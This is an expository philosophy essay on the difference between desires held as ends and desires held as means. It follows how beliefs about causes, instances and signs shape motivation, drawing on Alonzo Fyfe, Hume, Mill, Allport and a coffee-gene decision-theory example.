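# Desires-as-ends and desires-as-means: how beliefs about causes connect facts to motivation

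## Wanting a thing for itself and wanting it for what it brings about

Philosophers of action divide desires into two kinds. People want some things at least partly for their own sake, as most people want to be free of pain, and want other things only because they help bring about something else. A desire of the second kind depends on a belief about causes. If that belief changes, the desire may appear, move to a new object or vanish, so learning a fact about causes can change what someone sets out to do. Philosophers have long disputed whether learning facts can also change what people want for its own sake.

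Alonzo Fyfe gave an everyday example in *Beliefs and Values* (2007), a post on his own blog, Atheist Ethicist. Someone wants to go to the dentist this afternoon because they want to avoid pain later and believe the visit will help. Hardly anyone wants to be at the dentist's for itself. Fyfe calls the wish to avoid pain a "desire-as-end" and the wish for the visit a "desire-as-means". Academic philosophers draw the same distinction under other names.

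### Belief, desire and direction of fit

In the usual philosophical sense, to believe something is to take it to be true. Calling something a belief doesn't imply that the person doubts it or has deliberated about it. People hold many beliefs without thinking about them, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example that a coffee mug is on the desk. A desire is a state of wanting something to be the case. On most theories, even a desire for tea is a desire for a certain state of affairs, which the encyclopedia's entry *Desire* (2009) describes as that one drink some tea. An end is what someone wants to bring about. A means is anything the person could do or have that would help bring it about, and a means-end belief is the belief that one thing would help bring about another.

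Beliefs and desires explain action together. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge because Sydney wants a beer and thinks the fridge has one. Neither the desire nor the belief would explain the walk on its own.

The usual way of distinguishing beliefs from desires goes back to the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's basket doesn't match his list, he has made a mistake in his shopping. If it doesn't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record, and the detective corrects it by altering what he wrote (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit". When a belief doesn't match the world, the person should change the belief, whereas with an unsatisfied desire,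 the world should change. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, add that it would be wrong to drop a desire simply because it has not yet been satisfied.

In 1994, Michael Smith tried to make the comparison more exact. When a person sees an open door, a belief that the door is shut will tend to disappear, while a desire that it be shut will tend to persist and dispose the person to close it. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp 2001) describes cases that do not fit this pattern. A driver on a hot, dry road sees what look like puddles ahead but has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Smith could reply that the driver does not take the appearance to be accurate, but taking an appearance to be accurate is already a belief, so his account of belief would be circular. Some desires do not fit the pattern either.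 Sue supports whichever football team is doing well, so she really does want the 49ers to win but stops wanting it when they begin to lose.

These objections seriously weaken direction of fit as a definition. They do less to weaken the everyday contrast between belief and desire, since Sobel and Copp grant that different standards apply to the two. If the list and the shopping don't match, the detective still has to correct his list, while the shopper has to correct what he bought.

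### Desire as a disposition to act

Most philosophers who try to define desire start from what people do. Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". But people can want something without trying to get it. Someone can crave a mango, find none in the house and be unwilling to go out for one. The simplest definition is therefore that to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about, whether or not one does act.

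Defining a desire as a disposition to act so as to bring something about counts too many things as desires. A woman who stutters is disposed to act so as to stutter, but it does not follow that she wants to. The more common definition adds a belief, so that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. On this account, Janet wants a mango if she is disposed to go to the fridge, go to the shop, or ask a friend, depending on where she thinks she can get one. She may still want one while doing none of these, because she is asleep or wants something else more.

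The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ranks this as the most widely held theory of desire, but also describes objections to it. Dennis Stampe gave the example of a nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will produce a double fault, and who finds himself serving that way because of this belief. He is disposed to serve that way but does not want to double-fault. Other cases suggest that the definition excludes too much. For example, a person may wish never to have been born, though no action could bring that about. Defenders can answer that this is a wish rather than a desire. In the tennis case, they can answer that a desire is a state whose function is to produce action, and that the player's belief does not have this function.

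Another objection is that the definition misses what is attractive about the things people want. Lauria and Deonna retell a case from Warren Quinn, of a man who is disposed to switch on every radio he comes across. He does not enjoy it, does not want to listen to anything and sees no good in it. Quinn's intuition was that the man does not desire to turn on radios. Philosophers who agree tend to hold that desiring something involves seeing it as good in some way, a view that goes back at least to Aristotle. Lauria and Deonna also observe that philosophers since David Hume have mostly assumed the motivational view and seldom defended it in detail. That criticism is fair, but the motivational view is the natural one to use in tracing how beliefs change what people do, because it includes beliefs about means in its account of wanting. A person who wants a toothache to stop is disposed to do whatever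 they think will stop it, whether that is seeing a dentist, taking a pill or praying.

Both kinds of desire fit the definition. Someone who wants a dental appointment is disposed to look up the number and ring the surgery, just as someone who wants relief from pain is disposed to book the appointment. The two desires differ in why the person has them.

### From an end to a means

The dentist case has a simple pattern:

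- I want E.
- I believe that M would help to bring about E.
- So I want M.

Here E is avoiding future pain and M is going to the dentist. The "so" marks an explanation, not a proof. Cox (2020), in *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, uses the case of Jane, who wants to stay healthy and believes that exercise is a means to health. If she is less than fully rational, she may still not want to exercise. If she does want to exercise, and for that reason, her desire for health and her belief about exercise explain the new desire.

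The pattern can repeat. Cox takes the exercise example from Hume, who imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man exercises because he wants to stay healthy, and he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful. He can give no further reason for hating pain. Health is the end for which he exercises and also a means to avoiding pain, so it can be E in one instance of the pattern and M in the next.

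A desire for a means often depends on several beliefs at once. Fyfe gives the example of someone who says they want to stop at the store on the way home. The speaker wants steak for supper and believes that the store has steak, that the store will sell it, and that there is enough money in the bank to pay for it. If the speaker gives up any of these beliefs, they may no longer want to stop at the store, even though they still want steak as much as before.

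Fyfe's clearest case of a belief failing is a purchase of shares. Someone wants to buy 1,000 shares in a company solely to make money, then comes to believe that the company will soon file for bankruptcy. The wish to buy ends at once, but the wish to make money remains. The news has changed only the middle line of the pattern, the belief that buying the shares would make money, and the third line, the wish to buy them, depended on that belief.

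The buyer stops wanting the shares because that desire depended on a belief that owning them would bring in money. The news of the bankruptcy contradicts this belief, so the buyer gives it up, as people should when a belief conflicts with the facts. It may look as if the desire itself changed to fit a fact, which a desire ought not to do. But the fact that conflicts with the desire is that the buyer does not own the shares, and the buyer knew that all along and had it as a reason to call a broker.

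A new belief can also change what a person wants as a means to an end. In another of Fyfe's examples, a mother is about to feed her baby a formula she believes is healthy when she is warned that her container comes from a lot someone has poisoned. She no longer wants to give the baby that formula, but she still wants to feed the child and will presumably look for other food.

Wanting an end can lead a person to want its causes, but the person need not want its consequences. Fyfe made this point in a 2016 post on Atheist Ethicist about an imaginary man called Alph, who is alone in the universe and has a single desire, to be gathering stones. As he gathers them, a heap grows. Alph does not want the heap, which is only a consequence of doing what he wants, and once every stone is in it he has nothing left to gather. So he scatters the stones again. Scattering has no appeal of its own, and he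 wants to do it only because it lets him go back to gathering.

Many philosophers explain motivation entirely in terms of desires and means-end beliefs. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Sinhababu (2009) holds that action requires a desire and a means-end belief, and no other mental state. When a person has an outcome actively in mind as something they want, and believes that some action would bring it about, they have some motivation to perform that action. They may still not perform it, since a stronger desire, paired with a different belief, can lead them to do something else.

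### Hume on how a belief redirects a passion

Hume gave the classic statement of this view in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he used "passion" for both desires and emotions. In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he begins with the prospect of pain or pleasure, which makes a person averse to an object or drawn to it. The feeling then spreads to whatever the person believes is connected to that object by cause and effect. Reasoning finds these connections, and the person's actions change as the reasoning does, but the impulse to act comes from the prospect of pain or pleasure. Hume thought that someone who cares about neither the cause nor the effect cannot care that one produces the other.

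Hume thought that even arithmetic affects conduct only by informing our judgements about causes and effects. A merchant totals his accounts with somebody to learn what amount will pay his debt or serve him at market, not because the number interests him in itself.

In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, in the next book of the *Treatise*, Hume writes that reason can affect conduct in only two ways. A person can learn through reason that a proper object of some passion exists, which excites that passion, or can discover causal connections that supply a means of acting on a passion. A traveller who becomes afraid on learning that there is a bear in the wood is affected in the first way. If the traveller then learns which path leads out of the wood, reason works in the second way, by producing a new desire to take that path.

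Either kind of belief can be false, and Hume held that once a person sees the falsehood, "our passions yield to our reason without any opposition". Someone may long for a fruit because he supposes that it tastes excellent, but the longing stops once he is convinced that it does not. He may also will certain actions as means to some good. Hume calls this willing "only secondary" because it rests on the supposition that the actions will cause the good. When the person discovers that they will not, he becomes indifferent to them, as in the case of Fyfe's share purchase.

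Hume treats a mistake about the fruit's taste as an error about the object, and a mistake about how to get the fruit as a separate error about means. Yet he describes the first sort of error as supposing that pleasure lies in an object which has no tendency to produce it, and a belief about what an object tends to produce is a belief about causes. On that reading, the desire for the fruit was a desire-as-means from the start. Its end was the pleasure of eating, and discovering that the fruit tastes bad doesn't change that end.

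Fyfe and Hume are harder to reconcile when the desired object does not exist. A reader had suggested to Fyfe that the desire to serve God disappears when belief in God does. Fyfe replied that the desire stays, which is why some people who lose their faith suffer so much. He compared them to a parent who does not believe in an afterlife and whose child has died. The parent knows that nothing can now fulfil their hopes for the child's future, but still wants those things. Hume's remark about passions yielding seems too hasty here. It fits the parent's expectations, which do collapse, much better than the parent's love. It also fits desires-as-means, since the parent no longer wants to pay next term's school fees.

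Hume and Fyfe agree that a mistake about facts is not a defect of character. Hume thought a person who is wrong about how a fruit tastes, or how to reach it, is more to be pitied than blamed. Fyfe says that correcting such a mistake does not improve a person's character either. The warning stops the mother with the poisoned formula from doing something terrible, but it does not make her a better person, because she already wanted the right thing for her child.

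### Other names for the same distinction

Writers on desire use different terms for these two kinds of desire. What Fyfe calls a "desire-as-end", others call a terminal, intrinsic, final or ultimate desire. A desire-as-means is usually called an "instrumental" desire, and sometimes an "extrinsic" one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "extrinsic" and "instrumental" as synonyms, but "extrinsic" can also cover wanting a thing because it is an instance or a sign of something else, rather than because it causes something else.

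From here on, a desire-as-end is a desire for something at least partly for its own sake, and a desire-as-means is a desire for something because the person believes it will help bring about something else they want. The base of a desire-as-means is that belief together with the desire for the other thing. These definitions are close to the neutral definition that Cox finds widespread among philosophers, on which an instrumental desire is a desire rationally explained by another desire and a means-end belief. Fyfe's definition goes further because he treats talk of a desire-as-means as mere shorthand for its base, a claim that needs a separate argument.

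## What makes a desire a desire-as-end

People often want one thing for several reasons, so the same desire can be both a desire-as-end and a desire-as-means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire gives the example of its author's father. He wants his child to do well for the child's own sake, which makes this a desire-as-end. He also wants it because he would lose sleep if the child were doing poorly, so it is also a desire-as-means.

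A person can want something "for its own sake" even if that thing has no interests, though the phrase can suggest otherwise. People want pleasures for their own sake, as Tenen (2022) points out in *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ*, and a pleasure, unlike a child, has no interests. An end also need not benefit anyone. Bishop Joseph Butler observed in 1726 that revenge often makes people want someone else to be harmed, and they may want this even if they gain nothing by it.

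In practical reasoning, a desire and a belief lead to another desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* defines "ultimate" desires more exactly, as those that practical reasoning neither produces nor sustains. Taken strictly, this definition excludes the father's desire, because his belief about sleep helps sustain it. It also excludes any desire that began as a desire for a means but no longer depends on such reasoning. A definition based only on what supports the desire now avoids both problems. Under this definition, a person wants something as an end if at least some of their wanting does not depend on a belief that it would lead to something else they want, or that it is an instance or sign of something else they want.

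### The regress argument

In *An enquiry concerning the principles of morals* (1751), Hume argued that everyone must want something as an end. He drew this argument from the conversation about exercise, which ends when the man can give no reason for hating pain. Hume adds that the man might instead have said that he needs health for his work, wants the work for the money, and wants the money because it is "the instrument of pleasure". Hume thought it absurd to ask for a reason beyond that.

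The argument has four steps:

1. Whatever a person wants, they want either for its own sake or for the sake of something else they want.
2. If they wanted nothing for its own sake, every reason they gave for wanting a thing would mention some further thing they wanted, and so on without end.
3. Reasons of this kind cannot go on without end.
4. So there is something the person wants for its own sake.

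Hume simply asserts that an endless series of desires, each depending on the next, is impossible, but there are two good reasons to agree with him. First, people presumably have only a limited number of desires and beliefs. Second, if each desire got all its force from the next one, it is hard to see where any of the force would come from. Similarly, if everyone in a line could lend only what they had borrowed from the next person, the line would not produce any money, however long it was.

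A man who cannot give a further reason for wanting something may not have reached an end. He may not know why he wants it, or he may be acting from habit. John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that people keep doing many things from habit that they first did for some motive, sometimes against their own deliberate preference. Someone who still buys a newspaper he never reads may realize that he has no further reason to buy it and does not like newspapers either.

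When the last item in the series really is a desire, the argument shows only that no further desire supports it, which is enough to make it a desire-as-end on the definition above. Philosophers who think that desiring something involves seeing it as good will require more. Quinn's man who switches on radios has no further reason for doing so, and Quinn thought that he did not desire to switch them on at all. This objection makes little difference to Hume's own example, since hardly anyone doubts that people want to avoid pain.

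A desire can have other explanations even when it has no further reason of this kind. In *Worthiness and Second-Order Desires* (2007), a post on Atheist Ethicist, and in the discussion below it, Fyfe distinguishes "cause-reasons" from "end-reasons". The aversion to pain has a cause-reason, because millions of years of evolution produced it, but no end-reason, because people do not hate pain in order to achieve something else. Hume's argument therefore limits only how far one desire can explain another. His further conclusion that reason can never account for ultimate ends needs its own defence.

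The argument also leaves open what people want as ends and how many ends they have. Each series of reasons has to stop somewhere, but different series can stop at different ends. Both of Hume's examples stop at pleasure or pain, but others might stop at a child's happiness or the preservation of great works of art.

### Ends that support one another

Hume overlooked the possibility that a series of reasons might come back to where it started. A man might want to be healthy so that he can work, want to work for the money, and want the money to pay for a gym that keeps him healthy.

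Fyfe proposed something similar when a reader objected that explaining desires by further desires leads to a regress. Some philosophers think that beliefs support one another, with no foundational belief supporting all the rest. Fyfe suggested judging desires in a similar way, by how much each helps to fulfil or thwart the others. He also wrote that there is no "pure end", because anything a person wants as an end will affect other things they want.

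Hume could accept all of this. Someone who loves walking and loves company may find that each leads to more of the other, and so want both as ends and as means. But Hume has to rule out a circle in which the person wants nothing for itself. Suppose the man at the gym cares about health only for work, about work only for money, and about money only for the gym. This circle could hardly have started by itself, since each desire would have to exist before the desire that produced it. It might continue, though, if something else started it. Perhaps he took the job years ago to support a family who have since left. The regress argument is therefore stronger as an account of how desires begin than of how they continue. But if the man would resist giving up his routine, he probably wants the routine itself as an end.

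### Taking away the further effects

One way to find out whether someone wants something as an end is to ask whether they would still want it if they no longer believed in its further effects. A person who came to believe that dentists do nothing for teeth would stop wanting to visit one. But if the father discovered a pill that let him sleep soundly whatever happened to his child, he would still want the child to do well, so he wants this at least partly as an end.

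The test is useful because, as Gloor (2015) points out in *Means and Ends*, people can mistake a means for an end if the two nearly always go together. Biodiversity may be good for people, ecosystems and science, so someone who cares about it may not know whether they would care without those benefits. Gloor suggests thinking about a rare species of rodent that makes no difference to anything else. Anyone who would still want it to survive seems to want that for its own sake.

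People can easily get this test wrong by leaving some of the effects in place. Someone thinking about the rodent may still half-assume it will be useful, and the father may want to avoid guilt as well as sleepless nights. A desire can also outlast the belief that supported it without becoming an end.

The test can also fail in the opposite direction. Tenen describes a cyclist who values a bike for winning races but also admires its sleek design, which makes it fast. If the cyclist came to believe the bike was slow, they might stop admiring it too. The test would then count the bike as a mere means, although the cyclist had partly valued it for its own sake, because of what it could do.

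Heirlooms raise a related problem. A person may cherish a ring because their grandmother gave it to them, and would stop cherishing it if they learned it was a copy. The belief they would lose is about the ring's origin, not its effects, so the test gives the right answer if it removes only beliefs about effects. It would give the wrong answer if it required an end to survive the loss of any belief. Some philosophers deny that people value heirlooms for their own sake, but Tenen thinks a definition should not settle that dispute in advance.

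Asking whether a substitute would do also fails to separate desires-as-ends from desires-as-means. In another of Tenen's examples, Candace loses a ring that her partner's grandmother gave to her partner. She wants it back only because it makes her partner happy, yet no other ring would do. Conversely, someone may enjoy hearing a song on the radio for its own sake and be just as happy to hear it played again a few minutes later.

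### Grief and lost faith

Fyfe's grieving parents still want a future they know is impossible. Their desire fits the definition of desire as a disposition to act, because they would act at once if they thought anything could bring the child back.

But these parents have stopped believing that they can get what they want, whereas the test removes the belief that getting it would lead to something else. A desire-as-means can also survive the loss of hope. A patient may go on wishing for a drug that nobody makes any more, because she still believes it would cure her. So the parents' continuing desire does not show that it is a desire-as-end. Better evidence is that they would grieve just as much if someone else offered them all the practical help the child might have given them in old age.

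Fyfe also treats grief as evidence of what a person values. In the Atheist Ethicist post on beliefs and values, he describes a father who hears that his child is dead, shrugs and adjusts his calendar. Fyfe says this man never cared about the child. He says the same of anyone who claimed to value something but does not grieve on learning that it is gone or never existed. He is surely right about the father, but the general rule is too strong. As Tenen notes, people value pleasures for their own sake and do not usually grieve when one ends.

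Lost faith is harder to judge, because a believer may have several desires that are hard to tell apart. Someone who served God only to reach heaven would no longer want to serve after losing their faith, though they might still grieve bitterly over losing heaven. To find out whether a believer wants to serve God as an end, we would have to ask whether they would still want to serve if they believed in God but expected no reward. Fyfe's claim that the desire to serve remains after belief has gone is plausible for people who would, but much less plausible for people who were hoping for a reward.

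### Desires about desires

People also have desires about their own desires, which philosophers call second-order desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone woken by a drunken reveller. They want to yell at him, but they also want not to act on that desire, because he might throw rocks at the window. This second-order desire is a desire-as-means, and the encyclopedia suggests that most second-order desires are. David Lewis's theory of valuing, however, requires second-order desires that people have as ends.

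Fyfe agrees that most second-order desires are desires-as-means, but thinks that some are desires-as-ends. A person might want to stop craving chocolate because the craving gets in the way of other things they want, or might simply dislike being someone who craves chocolate. A husband might wish he felt more affection for his wife, and want this for its own sake.

One of Fyfe's readers replied that such desires never make sense as ends, because desires do not come from nothing and nobody would have these without some other desire to derive them from. But a desire can have a cause without being derived from another desire, as the aversion to pain does. Another commenter similarly argued that an injury or illness can change the brain, and so might produce a desire the person has no reason for.

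The reader may still be right about most actual people. Suppose the husband believed that feeling more affection would not affect how happy his marriage was and that his wife would never notice. Many husbands in this position would still wish they felt more affection. But a husband might wish this only because he wants to be a good husband and thinks that feeling affection is part of being one. Taking away the effects of the affection would therefore not show whether he wants it for its own sake.

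### How a means becomes an end

Mill thought that people come to want some things for their own sake after first wanting them as means. He wrote that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and is worth only what it will buy. But because people constantly associate money with getting what they want, they may come to want the money itself. Their desire to have it can become stronger than their desire to spend it, and can keep growing while their desires for the things it would buy fade. Mill gave a similar account of power, fame and virtue. He thought people first care about virtue because it leads to pleasure and protects them from pain, and may later love it for itself.

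The miser shows why the test must be worded carefully. He may want to own a great deal of purchasing power without ever using it. He might then lose all interest in his banknotes if his government cancelled the currency, but this wouldn't show that he wanted money only as a means. He should instead imagine that the money keeps its value but that he will never spend any of it. If he would still want more, he wants money at least partly as an end, unless he wants it for some other effect, such as feeling safe.

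Mill also held that people want nothing except happiness, so he described money, for the miser, as having become "part of" happiness. G. E. Moore ridiculed this in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), asking whether Mill thought the coins themselves were part of someone's pleasant feelings. Mill says the miser is happy merely to possess money, but if the miser wants money for the sake of that happiness, money is still a means. Mill's description of misers is hard to reconcile with his claim that people want only happiness, and the description is much easier to believe.

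The psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued that this kind of change is a normal part of growing up. By "functional autonomy" he meant that an adult motive can grow out of an earlier one and then continue without it. A man who first went to sea to earn a living still longs for it after he has become a wealthy banker. A mother who at first looks after an unwanted child because she fears the law or her neighbours' criticism, or hopes for support in old age, comes to love him and stands by him even when he has become a criminal and a drain on her resources. Allport wrote that the link between the new motive and the old one is "historical, not functional", so it is better to define a desire-as-end by what supports it now than by how it began.

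Some of Allport's evidence shows only that behaviour can outlast its original purpose. Rats that had learned a habit while hungry often kept it up when full, and workers who had sped up for special incentives kept up the pace after the incentives ended. Mill would call this habit, and it doesn't prove that the rats or the workers wanted the behaviour for its own sake. Allport's students are a better example of a desire-as-end. They take a subject because it is compulsory or to please their parents, become absorbed in it, and are later unhappy without it.

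Even in a case like this, a new end may have replaced the old one. The banker no longer needs the sea for his living, but he may long for it because it would get him away from the bank. To show that he wants the sea as an end, one would have to take away the benefits he expects today as well as those he expected as a young man.

The psychologist William McDougall objected that if means could turn into motives, skills that people have perfected should become ever stronger motives. Yet adults usually walk or get dressed for some other purpose. Allport replied that only a skill a person is still acquiring can become a motive. A child learning to walk does it for its own sake, and a craftsman goes on caring about his craft because he never perfects it. This reply fits the craftsman but does not explain the ex-sailor, who is not trying to get better at anything.

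In a more recent account, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Timothy Schroeder describes how a means might become an end without any reasoning. In his example, a young child wants to be dry and fed. If the child notices that its mother's presence helps, it will want her there as a means. But comfort also regularly follows her presence, and this repeated experience tends to make the child want her there for her own sake, whether or not it has noticed the connection. For a time the child may want her in both ways, as the father wants his child's welfare. If it later stops needing her help, it can still want her company.

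### Wanting something and its being valuable

Wanting a thing as an end is a fact about a person's mind, and it does not make the thing valuable in itself. A miser may want money for its own sake even if money is valuable only for what it buys, and something might be valuable in itself even if nobody wanted it.

Mill is often accused, by Moore among others, of confusing ends that people desire with ends that are desirable. He argued that just as the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. But "visible" means that people can see a thing, whereas "desirable" usually means worth desiring. Hume makes a similar jump in the regress argument. He begins by saying that one thing cannot always be the reason why another "is desired", and concludes that something must be "desirable on its own account". His argument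 supports only the conclusion that people desire something on its own account.

There is also a regress argument about value itself, according to which things that are valuable as means must eventually lead to something valuable in itself. In *Intrinsic Value and the Argument from Regress* (2007), Julia Tanner argues that the argument shows only that people need the idea of intrinsic value to think about moral value, not that anything has it.

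The common term "intrinsic desire" can add to the confusion, because "intrinsic value" has its own meaning. *Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard, 1983) separates whether something is good as an end or as a means from whether its goodness depends on conditions outside it. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) likewise distinguishes being valuable as an end from being valuable because of internal properties. This matters for desires too. Someone may want to keep their grandmother's ring for its own sake, even though it is special to them because of who gave it to them.

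Fyfe accepts that people want many things as ends but denies that anything has intrinsic value. When the philosopher Richard Chappell objected that believing in such value is enough to motivate people, Fyfe replied that the belief could motivate people who already wanted to do what has intrinsic merit, just as a belief about what pleases God can move someone who wants to please God, even if there is no God.

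## The belief in a desire-as-means: causes, instances and signs

Imagine a woman who wants to finish a marathon. She may want this because her sponsors will then give money to a hospital. She may also want it because she likes doing difficult things, and finishing a marathon would be one of them. Or she may want it because it would show that her heart has recovered from an operation. All three are extrinsic desires, meaning that she wants to finish on account of something else she wants. They differ in the belief that connects finishing with that other thing:

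- If she believes that M would help to bring about E, her desire for M is an instrumental desire, or desire-as-means.
- If she believes that M would be an instance of E, it is a realizer desire.
- If she believes that M would be a sign of E but not a cause of it, it is a signatory desire.

Each belief depends on different facts. If she learned that the sponsors had already paid, she would no longer need to finish for the hospital's sake, but finishing could still show that her heart was sound. A doctor could change her mind about that by telling her that people with damaged hearts often complete marathons.

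### Wanting something as an instance

In the Atheist Ethicist post on beliefs and values, Fyfe imagines cherishing a painting in his study because he wants to own famous works of art and believes it is a Van Gogh. When he learns it is a forgery, he no longer wants to keep it and might destroy it, but he still wants to own famous works of art. Fyfe calls this kind of value "participatory" because he believed the painting belonged to a set of things he values.

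The case resembles the share purchase, except that the buyer expected the shares to bring in money later. Owning a real Van Gogh is an instance of owning a famous painting, not a cause of it. The collector was wrong about who painted the picture, and an art historian could correct that mistake without mentioning the picture's effects. A dealer who wanted the picture in order to sell it would have a desire-as-means, and a forgery that fooled every buyer would suit the dealer just as well.

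Arpaly and Schroeder, in *In Praise of Desire*, distinguish realizer desires like the collector's from instrumental ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with the drunken reveller. For the person he woke, keeping quiet is a means to protecting the window, but that person may also want to be civil and tolerant for its own sake. Keeping quiet is an instance of civil behaviour, not a cause of it. The husband who wants to feel more affection as part of being a good husband also has a realizer desire.

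A person may stop wanting a painting when they learn it is a forgery, even if their desire for it was not a realizer desire. Someone might love one self-portrait because Van Gogh painted it, and have no interest in owning other famous pictures. They too would stop wanting it if it turned out to be a fake. Fyfe's collector is different because he still has a more general desire, which he could satisfy by buying another painting.

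### Wanting something as a sign

In *On Giving Yourself a Sign*, Dealy (2024) describes Tom, who has just texted Judy to ask whether she is attracted to him. Tom badly wants her to reply "Yes" because that would show that she already likes him. He does not want the reply for its own sake, and he doesn't think it would make her like him. In real life a "Yes" would also be useful, since Tom could then ask her out, but Dealy's Tom cares only about what it would show.

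The philosophers Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley named this kind of desire "signatory". Dealy adds to their definition the condition that the person must not also believe the sign is a cause. For example, a bath that will not drain is a sign of a blocked pipe but does not cause the blockage.

Dealy argues that a person can want a sign without hoping to learn anything from it, so Tom's hope for a "Yes" need not come from wanting to know how Judy feels. Suppose hackers encrypt Tom's messages so thoroughly that nobody will ever read them. He may still hope that there is a "Yes" among them. Similarly, a dying man called Damon wants Atlantis to have existed, and so hopes that Atlantean artefacts lie at the bottom of the ocean, though he has given up hope of ever finding out.

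These cases are less decisive than Dealy thinks. Tom's hope that the unreadable text says "Yes" is hard to separate from his hope that Judy likes him. If she liked him but her phone died before she could reply, he might have no reason to regret the missing text.

But Dealy does not need these cases, because people can want knowledge itself without wanting it as an end or as a means to one. For example, Yancy cares about the miners in a coal mine, although he can do nothing to help them. He wants to know whether canaries have died there, because their deaths would be a sign of poisonous gas. If he came to believe that canary deaths were not a sign of gas, he would immediately stop wanting to know about them.

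A desire can also depend on a belief without being extrinsic. McDaniel and Bradley proposed that every desire has a condition as well as an object. *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), a blog post about their article, gives the example of wanting an ice cream later if one still feels like it. If the appetite passes, the desire is neither satisfied nor frustrated but cancelled. The same may be true of a child who wants Santa to have a nice Christmas and then learns there is no Santa. This suggests another account of lost faith. Some believers may have wanted to serve God only on the condition that God exists. Losing their faith would then cancel the desire and need not leave them grieving.

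### What counts as a means

To believe that M is a means to an end E, it is enough to believe that M would make E more likely. Dealy likewise counts an act as a means if it would raise the objective chance of an outcome. M need not be a necessary condition, without which E cannot happen, or a sufficient condition, which guarantees E. Buying a ticket is necessary for winning a lottery, though it almost never leads to a win. Jumping into a lake is sufficient for getting wet, though there are other ways to get wet. Visiting the dentist is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding toothache, since a tooth may settle down by itself or go on hurting after treatment. People want all three of these things as means.

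A student in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* decides not to study for an exam because she reasons that, whether she is going to pass or fail, she will have more fun if she doesn't study. She ignores the effect of studying on her chance of passing, which is 90% if she studies and only 20% if she doesn't. Studying is a means to passing, even though it doesn't guarantee a pass and she might pass without it.

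The words "necessary" and "sufficient" can also mislead because they don't specify the direction of causation. Alph's heap of stones is in one sense a necessary condition of his gathering, since he cannot gather without making one, but it is not a means to gathering. And if Judy would write "Yes" only if she liked Tom, a "Yes" is sufficient for her liking him, but writing it does not make her like him.

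"More likely" is ambiguous in the same way. When a bath fails to drain, the owner has reason to think a blocked pipe is more likely, but the standing water does not help cause a blockage. For M to be a means to E, M must affect whether E happens.

Some means are part of a result, rather than a cause of it in the way that a pill is a cause of relief. Dealy gives the example of wanting Joe Biden to win Michigan in 2020 as a potential means to his winning the presidency. Michigan's electoral votes were part of the total that counted as victory, more than a cause of it. Winning Michigan was not an instance of winning the presidency either, since no single state is enough. It seems best to count such contributions as means, because people want them for the difference they make to the result.

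### Know-how in place of belief

Sinhababu argues, in *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (2008) and elsewhere, that every action needs a means-end belief. Yet people often act skilfully without being able to say what they believe about the means. To turn left, a cyclist first turns the handlebars slightly to the right. Most cyclists do this without noticing, and many would deny it if asked. It would be odd to explain their steering by a belief they would reject.

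Know-how seems to replace explicit belief at this level. The cyclist turns left because she wants milk and believes the shop on the left sells it, but she makes the movements by skill. If someone tells her the shop has closed, she will stop wanting to turn left, but if someone explains how handlebars work, she will probably steer as before. She improves her steering mainly by practice.

Philosophers disagree about whether know-how is a kind of knowledge of facts. Sinhababu's claim needs no change if it is, but otherwise requires either a very broad notion of belief or an exception for skill. This dispute makes little difference to desires-as-means, because the cyclist has no separate desire to turn the handlebars to the right. She could acquire one if she took a racing course and learned what the movement was for.

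Some actions need no further means. A person who wants to raise an arm normally just raises it. Dealy's definition covers these cases by counting doing something as a means to its being true that one does it.

### Coffee and the gene

Suppose a gene causes both a taste for coffee and a disease, and coffee itself is harmless. The disease affects 20% of people who drink coffee and 5% of those who don't. These figures would arise if a quarter of people with the gene fell ill, nobody without it did, and the gene were much more common among coffee drinkers.

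| Group | Carry the gene | Fall ill |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 coffee drinkers | 800 | 200 |
| 1,000 other people | 200 | 50 |

If all 1,000 coffee drinkers gave up coffee, 800 of them would still carry the gene and 200 would still fall ill. If coffee caused the whole difference, giving it up would prevent 150 of those illnesses.

The statistics are still useful as evidence. An insurer who knows only that a customer drinks no coffee should put the risk at 5%, not 20%. But if a coffee drinker gives up coffee hoping to join the safer group, her genes stay the same, and she changes only what an insurer might infer about her. If she understands this, her desire to stay well gives her no desire-as-means to give up coffee. She may still have a signatory desire, such as the wish that she had never liked coffee, since that would have been a sign that she lacked the gene.

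Tobacco companies told a similar story in the 1950s. As the public learned that smokers had much higher rates of cancer, the companies suggested that a gene caused both the cancer and the desire to smoke. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, they assumed that people who believed this would keep smoking. The story was false, because smoking does cause cancer, but the assumption was shrewd. A desire to quit in order to avoid cancer depends on the belief that smoking causes it, and the companies challenged that belief without disputing the statistics.

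Some philosophers would nevertheless let evidence of this kind guide a choice. According to evidential decision theory, people should choose the act they would be most pleased to learn they had chosen. According to causal decision theory, they should choose the act that would do most to bring about what they want. Suppose someone values drinking coffee at 1 and having the disease at −10. If she uses the figures for the two groups, the expected value of drinking coffee is 1 − (0.20 × 10) = −1, and the expected value of abstaining is −(0.05 × 10) = −0.5. On that calculation she should abstain, but causal decision theory implies that she should drink the coffee, because her risk is the same either way and the coffee is worth 1 to her.

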